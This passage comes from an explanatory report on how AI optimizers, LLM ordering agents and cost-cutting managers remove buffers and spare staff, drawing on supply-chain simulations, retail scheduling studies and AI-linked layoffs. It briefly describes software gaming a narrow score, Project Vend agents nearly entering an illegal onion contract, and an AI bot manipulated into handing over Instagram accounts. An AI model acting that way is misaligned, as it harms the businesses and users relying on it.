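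These results show that harmful goals exist, not that they are likely. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and call one of the goals they constructed "not particularly natural". A restaurant owner would probably notice that the customers were unhappy and change the weights.

The likelihood of harm depends partly on the size of the largest errors in the score. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, and *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarizes work on when this happens. Each plan's score is its true value plus an error. If extreme errors are rarer than extreme true values, a very high score usually means a good plan, and optimizing helps. If extreme errors are more common, a very high score mostly reflects a large error, and choosing plans with even higher scores becomes useless or harmful.

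*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives an example of over-optimization in which the true values are never extreme but the errors in measuring them can be. Cost per job may be such a measure, since it is fairly accurate in most weeks but badly wrong during a disaster.

### Is an AI manager different from a human cost-cutter?

People cut useful slack too, as the railroads did. A Harvard-led team compared 49 American hospitals that private equity firms bought between 2010 and 2017 with nearly 300 others. According to the American College of Emergency Physicians, the acquired hospitals cut staff spending in emergency departments and intensive care by 16% to 18%. Deaths in their emergency departments rose by 13% relative to the other hospitals, or seven more deaths per 10,000 visits.

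Zirui Song, one of the researchers, told Harvard Medical School that cutting staff in these departments "often means cutting the capacity to take care of people". But mortality in intensive care did not differ significantly from that at the other hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Staffing cuts, ED mortality increases follow private equity hospital acquisition, study finds*. The acquired hospitals transferred more patients elsewhere, especially sicker ones, which could hide some harm. They also weren't a random sample, so the cuts may not explain the whole increase in emergency department deaths.

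Narrow rewards also distort the work of people who mean no harm. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that paying people for the tasks an employer can measure may draw effort away from the tasks it can't. One of their examples, which *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) repeats, is a teacher who spends more time on test preparation when pay depends on test scores. In that case a fixed salary may work better.

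But the same paper argues that people fill gaps in their instructions in a way that a machine may not. Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box moved across a room, and one day there is a vase in the way. The worker walks around it, although the contract doesn't mention vases, because breaking it could mean paying for it, getting fired or feeling guilty. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes ignores the vase. Similarly, a human manager told to reduce the cost per job would probably know not to leave an operating theater without an elevator.

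This difference holds for optimization software and for policies that learn only from a score. It is less clear for LLM agents, which have learned from large amounts of human writing and can often recognize the unstated assumptions behind an instruction. The language model that recognized overdue shipments as lost used knowledge that the optimization software lacked. Experiments are needed to show whether such agents keep sensible buffers in practice.

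Human managers may also keep some slack for their own comfort, such as a nicer office. Software doesn't benefit from such comforts, so it may be better at removing waste. But an organization that has never measured how much spare capacity it needs may have enough only because nobody tried very hard to cut costs.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives some theoretical support to the idea that weaker optimization can be safer. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent with an imprecise goal does worse than one that ignores the goal, unless the goal contains an astronomical amount of information. When the agent's capabilities are limited, a goal with a modest amount of information can be enough to improve on the present. Software that can only set the number of technicians has very limited capabilities in this sense, which also limits the harm it could do.

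Speed is a clearer difference. The railroads cut their staff over about a decade, while software that revises its plan every week could remove the same share of slack in months, well before a slow-growing queue reached its full length. The software could also reverse a mistake quickly if the buffer was stock that it could reorder, but not if it was experienced technicians who had left for other jobs.

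An AI manager may also control more parts of an organization than any one person does. Wang and Huang assume that each tool added to an agent can interact with its other tools in new ways, and that nobody checks all of these interactions. If every pair of tools interacts, an agent with 10 tools has at least 55 aspects of quality to get right, and one with 20 tools has at least 210. The exact numbers depend on their assumptions, but the problem resembles that of the nurse who covers three wards. A system that manages both staffing and purchasing could cut spare technicians and spare parts at the same time, even though each was the backup for the other.

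An AI manager's consistency may matter most of all, because if one manager runs many hospitals, a mistake in its goal affects all of them. Human owners make different choices. *Financial Health After Private Equity Hospitals Are Sold*, which covers 36 hospitals that private equity firms sold, found that those bought by a second private equity firm tended to raise their spending, reversing some of the earlier cuts.

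Suppose 20 hospital groups each have a repair team like the one in the table. Half the managers are too cautious and keep spare capacity for 4 jobs a day, while the other half are too aggressive and keep enough for 1. Every team costs $1,300 a day. If all 20 groups switch to the same software with a price of $12.50, every team keeps spare capacity for 1 job and still costs $1,300 a day. But their combined spare capacity falls from 50 jobs a day to 20, so a group with a flood will find fewer technicians to borrow. The groups also lose the chance to discover the mistake by comparing lean teams with cautious ones.

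With the correct price of $50, the same software would keep spare capacity for 2 jobs a day in each of the 20 groups. Together, the groups would save $2,000 a day and have spare capacity for 40 jobs a day, which is more than the aggressive managers would have left and less than the cautious ones were paying for.

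## What do AI agents do with buffers in experiments and trials?

Optimization software given the correct price for waiting keeps the right buffer because it calculates how large the buffer should be. An LLM agent given the same price might not, since it usually reads a description of the situation and picks a number. Researchers have tested this mostly with inventory, which is easy to simulate and for which they can often calculate a good order quantity to compare with the agent's.

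### The beer game

Many of these tests use the beer game, a supply chain simulation that business schools have taught with since the 1960s. A retailer sells beer to customers and orders more from a wholesaler, which orders from a distributor, which orders from a factory. Each week, each of the four companies decides only how much to order. A company pays for holding unsold stock and for having unfilled orders. Orders and shipments take weeks to arrive, and only the retailer sees how much customers buy.

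People tend to play the beer game badly. When customers buy a little more than usual, the retailer runs low and orders extra. A week later the beer still hasn't come, so the retailer orders extra again. The wholesaler sees a surge in demand and orders even more. The factory ends up with huge orders followed by almost none. This pattern, in which order swings grow as orders pass up a supply chain from customer to factory, is called the bullwhip effect. In 1989, John Sterman traced much of it to players who don't fully count the beer already on its way to them.

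The game is a fair test of buffers because each company needs some safety stock, every extra unit has a cost, and a company that stocks up can leave its neighbors short.

### Stocking up before a typhoon

In *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026), an importer takes the distributor's place and receives goods by sea from an overseas factory. Customers buy between 0 and 8 units a day, averaging 4. Holding a unit costs 0.5 a day, and owing one to a customer costs 1.0 a day.

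On day 11, all four companies hear that there is a 50% chance that a typhoon will close the port for three days. An update on day 15 raises the chance to 70% or lowers it to 30%. The port either closes on day 17 or stays open. If it closes, the backlog takes until about day 31 to clear. An order needs four days to arrive, so the importer has only days 11 and 12 to order goods that will get through before a closure.

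Joo and colleagues used a simple order-up-to rule as a benchmark. Each company orders enough to bring its stock, including goods on their way, back to a fixed target. Under this lean rule, the retailer, wholesaler and importer each keep a safety stock of 4 units, about one day's sales. A stock this small is cheapest in normal weather because a shortage costs only twice as much as a leftover.

The researchers then tried adding a buffer when the warning came. A three-day closure holds up 12 units, so a 50% chance of one means an expected shortage of 6. Over 1,000 simulated sequences of customer demand, the best choice was to add about 3 units, half the expected shortage, and only at the importer. This lowered the chain's average cost by about 1%. Adding the full 6 units made almost no difference, and adding 12 raised the cost by 5%. If all four companies added the full buffer, the cost rose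 by about 10%, because the retailer and wholesaler pulled stock away from the importer just before the importer needed it.

Four language models then each ran a whole chain, with a separate copy of the model deciding for each company. They faced ten of the demand sequences. In the table, the extra units are how many more units the four companies together ordered between days 11 and 15, when the update pointed toward a closure, than in the same chain without a warning. The rule in the first row adds the full expected shortage at the importer after a warning.

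| Who ran the chain | Cost in normal weather | Added cost of a closure without warning | Extra units ordered after the warning | Effect of the warning on average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order-up-to rule | 593 | +55 | 14 | −2 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 618 | +47 | 13 | +17 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 686 | +37 | 26 | +26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 852 | +15 | 47 | +62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,051 | +14 | 33 | +169 |

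Three of the four models over-ordered by roughly two to three times the rule's amount. The warning raised the average cost of all four chains. For Opus and Sonnet, it raised costs on all ten demand sequences, which is very unlikely to be chance. It did so on only five sequences for Terra and seven for Sol, so the true average increase for those two could be close to zero. Even when the port did close, the warning didn't lower any chain's average cost.

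A closure without warning hardly affected the Opus and Sonnet chains because they already held a lot of stock, but this protection was not worth its cost. The Opus chain cost 259 more than the rule in normal weather, mainly because of the extra stock, and saved 40 when the port closed. Even if a typhoon closed the port in every 40-day run, the extra cost would be more than six times the saving. Closures happened to cost little in the ten sequences. Over the full 1,000, a closure cost the rule about 116, so even preventing the whole loss would not justify spending 259.

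This judgment depends on the costs in the game. A larger stock would make more sense if running out cost nine times as much as holding a spare unit, as it did for the elevator-motor supplier. But the models had the game's costs and still held far more stock than those costs justified.

### Extra stock in the wrong place

A chain can over-order and still run short. When the warning was right and the port closed, the Sonnet wholesaler ordered more from the importer, both before and during the closure, than it would have without the warning. The importer ran out of stock while it could not restock, and its backlog tripled. The Terra, Sol and Opus chains lost money by paying to hold extra stock, but most of the Sonnet chain's loss in this case came from the shortage its own stockpiling caused.

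Sonnet also ordered at the wrong time. It placed only 27% of its extra orders on days 11 and 12, compared with 38% to 51% for the other models. During the closure, its importer ordered about 2 more units a day than expected from its stock and incoming orders, although nothing could arrive until the port reopened.

One likely reason is a habit Sterman found in people, who gave too little weight to goods already on order. In his experiments, a unit on order reduced a player's next order by only about a third as much as a unit in stock did. Joo and colleagues estimated the same ratio for the language models at 47% to 90% for Terra, Sol and Opus, depending on the company, and at most 27% for Sonnet. Sonnet's retailer and factory even ordered more when more was already on its way. Four models are too few to prove that ignoring goods on order caused the larger loss.

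False alarms were also expensive. When the update made a closure less likely, the rule ordered slightly less than usual to use up its buffer, while Sol, Opus and Sonnet still ordered more than usual. They had already placed most of their extra orders by then and could not cancel them. Depending on the model, 44% to 90% of the loss from the warning came from cases in which the port stayed open.

These results all come from one wording of the prompt, with the models set to reason only briefly. A prompt that showed each company its stock and goods on order as a single total might improve the results considerably.

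### Identical games, different costs

Language models can also do very well at the beer game. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared them with teams of more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played under the same conditions. Alibaba's small Qwen-3 4B model, working without help, had costs 77% below the students'. With better instructions, shared information and a spending limit, its costs were 80% below. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini had costs 33% below the students' without help, but its predecessor, GPT-4o mini, had costs roughly double the students', so the choice of model mattered more than anything else the researchers changed.

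Those are averages over 30 games. Costs varied from game to game, even though the customers and instructions were the same. GPT-5 mini averaged 3,927, but one game cost 8,644. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick averaged 4,026, with a worst game of 8,912. Qwen-3 4B was steadier, with an average of 1,585 and a worst game of 2,847. A firm that hands its ordering to one of these agents gets a single run, so its costs could be well above the average.

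The differences between games start small. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so the wholesaler might order 10 units in one game and 14 in another. That changes how much stock it has next week, which changes its later orders and those of every company upstream. Long and colleagues call this "agent bullwhip" because the differences grow both over time and toward the factory. The differences appeared even when customers bought exactly 4 units every week.

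Large differences remained even when Long and colleagues asked the model 10 or 100 times for each decision and used the most common answer. They conclude that the model has no stable way of deciding how much to order, so asking again mostly repeats its mistakes.

In *MANGO Arena*, Amar (2026) found even larger differences between runs of a similar game. Each company can lose sales but doesn't build up a backlog, and in some games a fire stops the supplier's production for three of the 12 periods. Three small models played six games each. Amar then played two of the models' games again with the same customers. In one of GPT-6 Luna's games with a fire, the variance of the supplier's orders was 8 times that of customer demand the first time and 134 times the second, even though every request to the model worked both times.

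This was enough to reverse a conclusion about the fire, which seemed to make Luna's factory orders about six times as variable in the second round of games but seemed to make no difference in the first. The pilot had only three demand sequences for each condition, and Amar argues that measuring how a particular model responds to a disruption requires many more.

### Empty orders that were not empty shelves

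According to Amar, the agents also ordered in batches. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Luna ordered nothing in 39% to 60% of their decisions, compared with 17% for a textbook order-up-to rule. A typical Luna retailer ordered nothing for a period or two while it used up its stock, then ordered 18 or 24 units at a time. The agents still filled at least 94% of customer demand in every game, which suggests that they were not habitually running without a buffer.

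Batches make sense when each order has a fixed cost, such as a delivery fee, but this game has none. Batches also cause trouble for companies farther up the chain, which get large orders alternating with none. In five of six comparisons, chains run by language models finished with less cash and stock than chains run by scripted rules.

Some of the zero orders came from technical failures. In the first round, 22 of DeepSeek's 288 requests failed, mostly because the model reached its text limit before answering, and the game recorded each failure as an order of zero. Amar raised the limit, which cut the failures to 7, and began counting them separately. A business that connected a model to its ordering system in the same way could lose part of its safety stock to an unnoticed technical fault.

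The game also offers a little evidence about cash. Companies can't borrow, and the game blocks any order they can't pay for. It blocked only eight of 864 orders for that reason, so the agents seldom tried to spend money they didn't have. This alone doesn't show that they kept a sensible reserve.

In the typhoon experiment, all four models' orders varied less than customer demand in normal weather, but in Amar's game the retailer's orders varied 7 to 25 times as much as demand. The two experiments used different models, instructions and rules for unfilled orders, so it isn't clear which of these caused the difference.

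### What a better agent or more information changes

Upgrading one company's AI agent can raise the total cost of a supply chain. Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, ran the beer game with older DeepSeek and GPT models, then replaced one company's model with a version that reasons for longer. When they upgraded the wholesaler, distributor or factory, that company's costs fell, but the chain's total cost rose. Each agent had instructions to lower its own costs, and the stronger one did this better, at the others' expense. Upgrading all four companies lowered the total cost.

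Jiang and colleagues also showed the agents the other companies' stock and backlogs, which made orders steadier and removed the harm from upgrading a single agent. But in the experiment by Long and colleagues, the same kind of information often made the bullwhip effect worse, and agents did better when they received only the current week's customer demand. The two experiments used different models and instructions, so a firm would have to test this with its own agents.

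Jiang and colleagues report that language models ordered much more steadily than people, but the gap comes mostly from a few people who placed enormous orders, which the models rarely did. They measured how much each company's orders varied over a game. Without shared information, the average variance was between 29 and 58 for the models and over 1,000 for two sets of human players. The medians were much closer, at 12 to 23 for the models and 20 to 31 for the people, so a typical human player was only a little less steady than a typical model.

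### Budget caps and further training

Limiting what an agent can spend is a simple way to prevent enormous orders. In one test, Long and colleagues set each company's limit at twice total customer demand, so a company that ran out of stock could no longer order ten times what it needed. Budget caps lowered average costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini, 39% for GPT-4o mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. For Qwen-3 4B, Long and colleagues give the saving as 3% in one place and 22% in another. Where they report 22%, they also report that the cost of the worst game fell by 45% and variation between games fell by about half.

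A cap can prevent buffers that are too large, but it can't make an agent order more when its safety stock is too small, and it may stop the agent from ordering enough in an emergency. Long and colleagues knew how much their simulated customers would buy, so they could choose a limit that left plenty of room. If customers had wanted more than twice the expected amount, the same cap would have blocked orders that the companies needed.

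Further training helped more. The researchers had Qwen-3 4B play many simulated games with random demand and adjusted it to favor decisions that lowered costs. When one shared model learned from the experience of all four companies, its average cost fell from 1,585 to 952 and its worst game from 2,847 to 1,353. These gains came without a cap, so most of the wild orders seem to come from a lack of training in managing stock.

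When each company had its own model that learned only from that company's costs, the trained agents did worse than the untrained model. Long and colleagues conclude that agents need feedback on the costs of the whole chain. But their best results with the shared model came from training that also scored each decision by the costs of the company that made it. The benefit may have come from learning in all four positions rather than from a score that covered the whole chain. Either way, training can produce an agent that handles its own stock badly and disrupts its suppliers.

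### Too little of what is costly to miss

The agents in the typhoon experiment mostly held too much stock, but agents in other tests have held too little. In *Large Language Newsvendor*, Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025) gave three older models the newsvendor problem, which is to decide how much to buy before knowing demand. The product sells for 12 francs, and leftover units are worthless. Demand is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300, with an average of about 150.

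When a unit costs 3 francs, running out is more expensive than having leftovers, so the best order is 225, which is average demand plus a buffer of 75. When a unit costs 9 francs, leftovers are more expensive, so the best order is 75, well below average demand. The table shows the average orders over 15 rounds, next to those of people in an experiment from 2000.

| Who ordered | High margin (best order 225) | Low margin (best order 75) |
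|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 182 | 175 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 169 |
| LLaMA-8B | 148 | 158 |
| People | 177 | 134 |

The models ordered too little of the high-margin product, which was costly to run out of, and too much of the low-margin product, which was costly to have left over. People made the same mistakes but did respond to the margin, ordering 43 more units when it was high. GPT-4 ordered only 7 more when it should have ordered 150 more. LLaMA-8B ordered less of the high-margin product than of the low-margin one and kept no buffer.

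In this problem, GPT-4's oversized stock on the low-margin product cost much more than its missing buffer on the high-margin product. If GPT-4 had placed its average order every round, it would have earned about 976 francs a round on the high-margin product, only 4% less than the best possible 1,013. On the low-margin product, its average order would have lost about 89 francs a round, while the best order earns about 113.

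Results also depended on the pattern of demand. When Liu and colleagues used a skewed pattern, with many rounds of ordinary demand and a few of very high demand, GPT-4 and GPT-4o ordered almost exactly the right amount of the high-margin product. This may have been luck, because the best order was 165, close to the average demand that the models tended to choose anyway.

*AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025), which also used a high-margin product, found similar errors in some of a different group of models. GPT-4o ordered close to average demand and DeepSeek-V3 ordered less than that, so neither kept a proper buffer. GPT-4.1 ordered an amount more than halfway from average demand to the best order, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed no sign of the bias.

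Another of their tests is closer to running a real warehouse, because stock carries over from one period to the next and both demand and delivery times are random. The table gives average stock as the number of periods of average demand it would cover.

| Model | Average stock | Share of periods with a shortage | Average cost per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.4 | 25% | 332 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4.1 | 29% | 542 |
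| Qwen-2.5-72B | 6.8 | 26% | 649 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.7 | 54% | 794 |
| GPT-4o | 4.6 | 46% | 1,090 |

DeepSeek-V3 kept the least stock and ran short more than half the time. Qwen-2.5-72B kept four times as much. It also kept roughly three times as much as GPT-4.1 but ran short about as often, so most of that extra stock was waste. GPT-4o kept nearly twice as much as GPT-4.1 and still ran short in almost half of all periods, probably because its orders came at the wrong times. Judged only by average stock, GPT-4o's buffer would have looked generous.

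All of these models are at least a year old, and newer ones may well do better at a problem with a known formula. But the typhoon experiment used recent models and also gave them clear prices, so the difficulty is not limited to older models.

### Stockpiles and spare capacity after a shortage alert

Spare stock at one company can be a poor substitute for spare capacity at another. *ShortageSim* (Cui, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) simulated shortages of medicines in the United States. Language models played the manufacturers, a group of hospitals that buys from them, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can announce a shortage. Manufacturers can pay to expand their capacity, but the added capacity takes one period, a quarter of a year, to become available.

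The researchers compared an FDA that announces only confirmed shortages with one that also warns of possible ones. With early warnings, the hospitals' average stockpiling rose from 7.7% to 16.9%. Total supply barely changed, because manufacturers were unsure how long the extra demand would last and didn't expand capacity.

The hospitals weren't necessarily wrong to stockpile. In the simulation, holding a spare dose costs less than the penalty for a missing one, and Cui and colleagues did not calculate the best amount to stock. A single agent buys for all the hospitals, so the simulation also can't show one hospital's stockpile leaving another without medicine, which may be the main harm in practice.

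For one set of shortages, which began when manufacturers stopped production, the simulated durations were on average within 5% of the real ones. But the researchers tested early warnings on a different set, for which the FDA had given no cause. The simulated shortages in that set ended about 35% too soon, so the stockpiling figures are less reliable.

The number of manufacturers also affected spare capacity. With only two, an agent was willing to expand when its competitor had a breakdown, because it could expect to win the lost business. With more competitors, each agent invested less and left the others to hold the reserve, much as a human manufacturer might. The agents' explanations also mentioned competitors more often and favored keeping capacity as it was.

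### An AI agent with a real shop

Trials with real businesses have produced less information about buffers. For about a month in 2025, Anthropic and the evaluation company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office (*Project Vend*, 2025). Willison, in *Project Vend*, quotes some of the instructions. The agent would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0, and it was not to order much more than about 30 of each product, which was the amount that fit in storage. These instructions set a maximum for stock but no minimum, and they gave the agent a reason to keep some cash without suggesting how much.

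The shop lost money in the first phase. In the second, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models ran it with better tools. The agent could always see what it had paid for each item and could take a customer's payment before ordering. Weeks with a loss became rare.

Taking payment before ordering an unusual item means the shop doesn't have to keep it in stock or spend its own cash on it, so it needs less of both buffers. But Anthropic published the shop's sales and profits without its stock levels or cash reserves, so nobody can judge from the results whether the agent kept too much or too little. People also approved purchases and filled the shelves, and they may have prevented some mistakes.

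A second agent, acting as the shop's chief executive, set targets such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, neither of which rewarded keeping a reserve. The two agents also nearly agreed to a contract under which the shop would pay the difference if the price of 400 pounds of onions rose above 65 cents a pound. At $1.30 a pound, the shop would have owed $260. They dropped the plan after an employee told them that US law bans such contracts, not because they had checked whether the shop could afford the loss.

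Alibaba's learned ordering policy, which cut stock without a noticeable rise in shortages, is still better evidence from real operations. However, it isn't a language model, and it was trained at length on a single task, as was Long and colleagues' version of Qwen-3 4B.

### Tests that put a price on running out

In nearly all of these experiments, the agents had information about the penalty for running out. The typhoon experiment charged 1.0 a day for each unit owed. In the newsvendor problem, each missed sale meant a lost profit that the agent could calculate from the price and the cost. Amar's retailers lost $20 on each missed sale, and the game disqualified any company that filled less than 90% of its orders. Even Alibaba's policy lost points for sold-out products.

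The agents therefore had a reason to keep a buffer but misjudged its size, some ordering too much and others too little. Software that removes slack because its score gives slack no value fails in a different way. A researcher could test for that failure by running the beer game with a charge for holding stock and none for running out. An agent that only optimized its score would soon have empty shelves, while one that also took into account the purpose of a supply chain might keep some stock anyway.

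It is hard to guess which of these an LLM agent would do. In the typhoon experiment, retailers with two other companies between them and the port stocked up against its closure even though the stated costs didn't justify it, and similar caution might protect slack that has no price. But GPT-4 barely changed its orders when the cost of a missed sale tripled, so its buffers may have had little to do with the harm of running out. The experiments also dealt almost entirely with goods, which are easier to replace than experienced staff.

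## What happens to spare staff capacity when AI schedules or replaces workers?

A hospital group that runs short of elevator technicians may need years to train new ones, much longer than the four weeks it takes a supplier to get more elevator motors. Shops, warehouses and call centers already use software to decide who works when, and researchers have tested some of those decisions in real workplaces.

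### How scheduling software sets shifts

*Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018) describes how a typical retail chain builds a schedule. To plan week 20, the finance department looks up a store's sales or visitor numbers for week 20 of the previous year, and a formula adjusts them for business trends and the weather. A second formula converts expected sales into hours of work. The software gives those hours to full-time staff first, then divides the rest among part-timers based on when they have said they can work.

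This process counts labor hours but usually leaves out the cost of replacing people who quit, the mistakes of new staff, and the time managers spend correcting the schedule. A store manager at the clothing chain Gap said that when a store went over its hours, the whole district got an email with that store highlighted in red. Headquarters found it much harder to see the sales a store lost because nobody was free to help a customer.

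Lean scheduling also moves some of the spare capacity into workers' free time. Part-timers usually offer more hours than they get. In the Gap stores that Williams and colleagues studied, hourly staff were scheduled for about 17 hours a week, and about half of the part-timers wanted more. Someone who offers 30 hours and gets 17 keeps 13 hours open without pay. Until late 2015, Gap also used on-call shifts, which it could cancel a few hours before they started.

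That reserve was less reliable than it appeared in the software's records, because 49% of part-timers had a second job. It could cover a planned vacation fairly well, but it often failed in an emergency. In stores with an app for offering shifts to colleagues, staff picked up 72% of the shifts posted at least a week ahead, half of those posted one to three days ahead, and only 30% of those posted less than a day ahead.

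### What happened when Gap made schedules steadier

Williams and colleagues ran an experiment in 28 Gap stores in San Francisco and Chicago between November 2015 and August 2016. All 28 gave two weeks' notice of schedules and stopped using on-call shifts. Nine stores made no other changes. The other 19 added the app, set standard shift times, gave people similar shifts from week to week, and aimed to offer a core group at least 20 hours a week. Thirteen of the 19 also got extra staff at times when the researchers expected more staff to raise sales. The scheduling software kept running, but managers in the 19 stores usually overrode part or all of its schedules.

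The 2018 report estimated that sales rose by 7%. *Doing Well by Doing Good*, a journal article by Kesavan, Lambert and colleagues (2022), gives a more conservative estimate of 3.3%. It compares stores by the group they were assigned to, regardless of how fully their managers followed the plan. Labor hours fell by 1.8%, so sales per labor hour rose by 5.1%.

The stores did better with slightly fewer total hours, which is evidence against simply adding staff. This also suggests that the software's schedules were inefficient even by the usual measure of sales per hour. The stores probably improved partly because experienced staff became less likely to leave, although overall turnover didn't change. Managers also said that people who worked regular shifts knew where products were and needed less supervision. In one large store, the time needed to prepare the schedule fell from three days to four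 hours.

The experiment can't show which of the changes mattered most. It was also small, and three of the 19 stores had helped develop the plan and weren't assigned to the group at random.

Changes in visitor numbers explained only 30% of the variation in weekly payroll hours. Managers blamed much of the rest on headquarters. One store expected 250 boxes and received 11. Another had four days to add 100 to 150 hours of work before a visit by company leaders. Scheduling software can respond to these surprises by changing shifts, but headquarters could prevent many of them. As with the elevator inspections, steadier work reduces the need for spare capacity.

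### How a staff shortage can sustain itself

Even stores with steady schedules can have too few people. In *Estimating the impact of understaffing on sales and profitability in retail stores*, Mani, Kesavan and Swaminathan (2015) used hourly data from 41 stores of one chain and found that all were regularly understaffed during a three-hour peak. In a working paper with the same title, they estimated that matching staff to the flow of visitors would raise profitability by 5.74%. A weekly total of hours can hide this shortage because extra staff in quiet hours offset the gaps in busy ones.

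Forecasts based on past sales can make a staff shortage permanent. Retail Dive describes research on a clothing chain whose stores made 85% to 95% of the sales they could have made. Last year's sales figures don't include customers who left because they couldn't find help, so a schedule based on those figures plans for too few people again. According to MIT Sloan, even a slight increase in staff would have paid for itself in extra sales.

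Suppose a store loses 0.5% of its sales for every 1% it cuts from staff hours. Headquarters raises its target for sales per hour, which cuts the store's hours by 8%, and sales fall by 4%. Next year's forecast is 4% lower, so the software cuts hours by another 4%. Sales fall by another 2%, and the cuts continue, each smaller than the last. Hours end up about 15% lower and sales about 8% lower, although nobody decided on a cut that large. Forecasting from visitor counts would reduce the problem, since those counts include people who leave without buying, but wouldn't eliminate it, because some of those people may not come back.

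A retailer can escape this cycle by measuring what an extra hour of work is worth. In *Setting Retail Staffing Levels*, Fisher, Gallino and Netessine (2021) estimated this from days when a store happened to have more or fewer staff than planned, for example because someone didn't show up. Because these gaps were accidental, they could separate the effect of staffing on sales from the tendency of busy stores to hire more people. They checked their estimates in a few test stores, then changed staffing in 168 stores for six months. Revenue rose by 4.5%, and annual profit by nearly $7.4 million.

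The value of extra staff varied widely and was highest in stores with high potential demand, nearby competitors and experienced managers. Netessine told Knowledge at Wharton that in some stores the value of an extra dollar of labor was negative. Software that used these estimates would improve staffing by adding people in some stores and removing them in others. But the estimates cover sales over a few months, so they probably miss slower effects such as the loss of people who know how to train others.

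### Stress, turnover and time to help

Newer scheduling models account for more of the effects of overwork. *Call-Center Staff Scheduling Considering Performance Evolution under Emotional Stress* (2025) compares two versions of the same learning algorithm, one of which accounts for stress making people work less well. The version that ignored stress typically scored two to three times as high on a measure where lower is better. It had planned for people to keep working at a pace they couldn't sustain. The size of the gap depends on how accurately the model represents stress, so a real call center might gain less.

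Turnover is harder to put into one formula. Apaolaza, Gallino and Kwon analyzed 280 million shifts at 20 US retail chains and found that predictability, fairness, fatigue and managers' flexibility all influenced whether people stayed, but the size of each effect varied from place to place (Harvard Business Review, 2026). A chain could estimate these effects for each store from data it already has. If it applied the same penalty for an unpredictable shift at every store, it would probably spend too much on stable schedules at some and lose workers at others.

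Time to help a colleague may be the easiest kind of staff slack to remove by accident. Flexible scheduling tools assign tasks by customer demand and the skills required, usually without measuring each person's output. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025) describes Amazon warehouse systems that go further and track individual workers. Depending on what such a system records, a worker who spends five minutes showing someone how to clear a jam could look idle. If workers have individual output targets, they have a reason to stop helping each other, even if the warehouse as a whole would lose out.

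### Job cuts in the name of AI

Scheduling software divides up hours that someone else has approved. Layoffs are a separate decision, which executives made in the cases below.

Some companies are cutting jobs to pay for AI before it has saved them much work. In *Workforce cuts risk undermining AI investments*, Woollacott (2026) reports research by the advisory firm Gartner on businesses with at least $250 million in annual revenue. Of these, 54% plan to fund AI through cost-cutting and fewer staff in areas such as sales and administration. A quarter have already funded it with savings on staff or consultants, while only 4% have used savings from AI they already run. These figures suggest that companies often cut slack to fund AI, rather than waiting for AI to create it. However, nearly half of the businesses have also added new money to their budgets for AI.

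Meta planned much larger cuts than it made. According to Reuters' *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), executives met in January 2026 and planned for AI to take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees. They explored cutting many teams by as much as 60%, with layoffs in May and another round of restructuring in November. The company laid off 10% of its staff in May but called off planning for the November cuts. By then, employees were in revolt, and internal data suggested that AI agents weren't delivering the productivity gains executives had hoped for.

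Orosz (2026), in *The Pulse*, reports that even the smaller cuts shrank some teams by 30% to 40%, and that these teams struggled with their workloads. Around the time of the layoffs, Meta also moved 20% to 30% of the engineers in its infrastructure and product teams to labeling data for AI training. A series of outages and security failures followed, including one that let anyone take over an Instagram account by asking an AI bot to change the account's email address. The timing doesn't prove that the staff cuts caused these failures. The account of lost expertise comes from conversations with some teams, which may not be typical of the company.

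In other cases, it is unclear whether AI had much to do with the cuts. The software company Monday.com announced that it would cut more than 600 jobs, a fifth of its staff, and linked the change to an "AI-driven growth strategy". Its co-chief executive wrote that the company wasn't cutting the jobs to reduce costs or replace people with AI (McEachran, 2026, *Why IT leaders need to be involved in layoff decision-making*). Companies may mention AI to please investors or play it down to avoid upsetting employees. Counting layoff announcements that mention AI would therefore be a poor way to measure how much slack AI has removed.

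Some employers have already reversed their cuts. In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The union said that calls were rising and that team leaders were having to answer them. In August the bank reversed the decision, apologized, and said the jobs were not redundant. It had overestimated how much work the bot would take away, but could correct the mistake cheaply because it did so within weeks.

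Gartner (2026) predicts that by 2029 employers will rehire 30% of the people they dismissed and replaced with AI, often at a higher cost. This forecast depends on companies not improving their planning, and it implies that most of the people replaced would not be rehired. Some of them may have been doing work that AI can do, and some may have left a gap that nobody filled.

### What leaves with spare staff

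Dhruvaraj (2026), in *30% of AI-displaced workers may need to be rehired by 2029*, reports that Gartner is concerned about weaker talent pipelines and the loss of institutional knowledge. Orosz writes that some of the Meta engineers who moved to data labeling had critical knowledge of their teams' systems, which the teams lost when the engineers left. Because the engineers still worked at Meta, the company's headcount would not have shown the loss.

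Much of this knowledge is about exceptions. A technician at the hospital group might know that a particular elevator reports a motor fault whenever its door sensor gets wet. If no one wrote that down, software trained on the repair records may keep ordering new motors. The knowledge is of little use in dry months, and payroll records don't show who has it.

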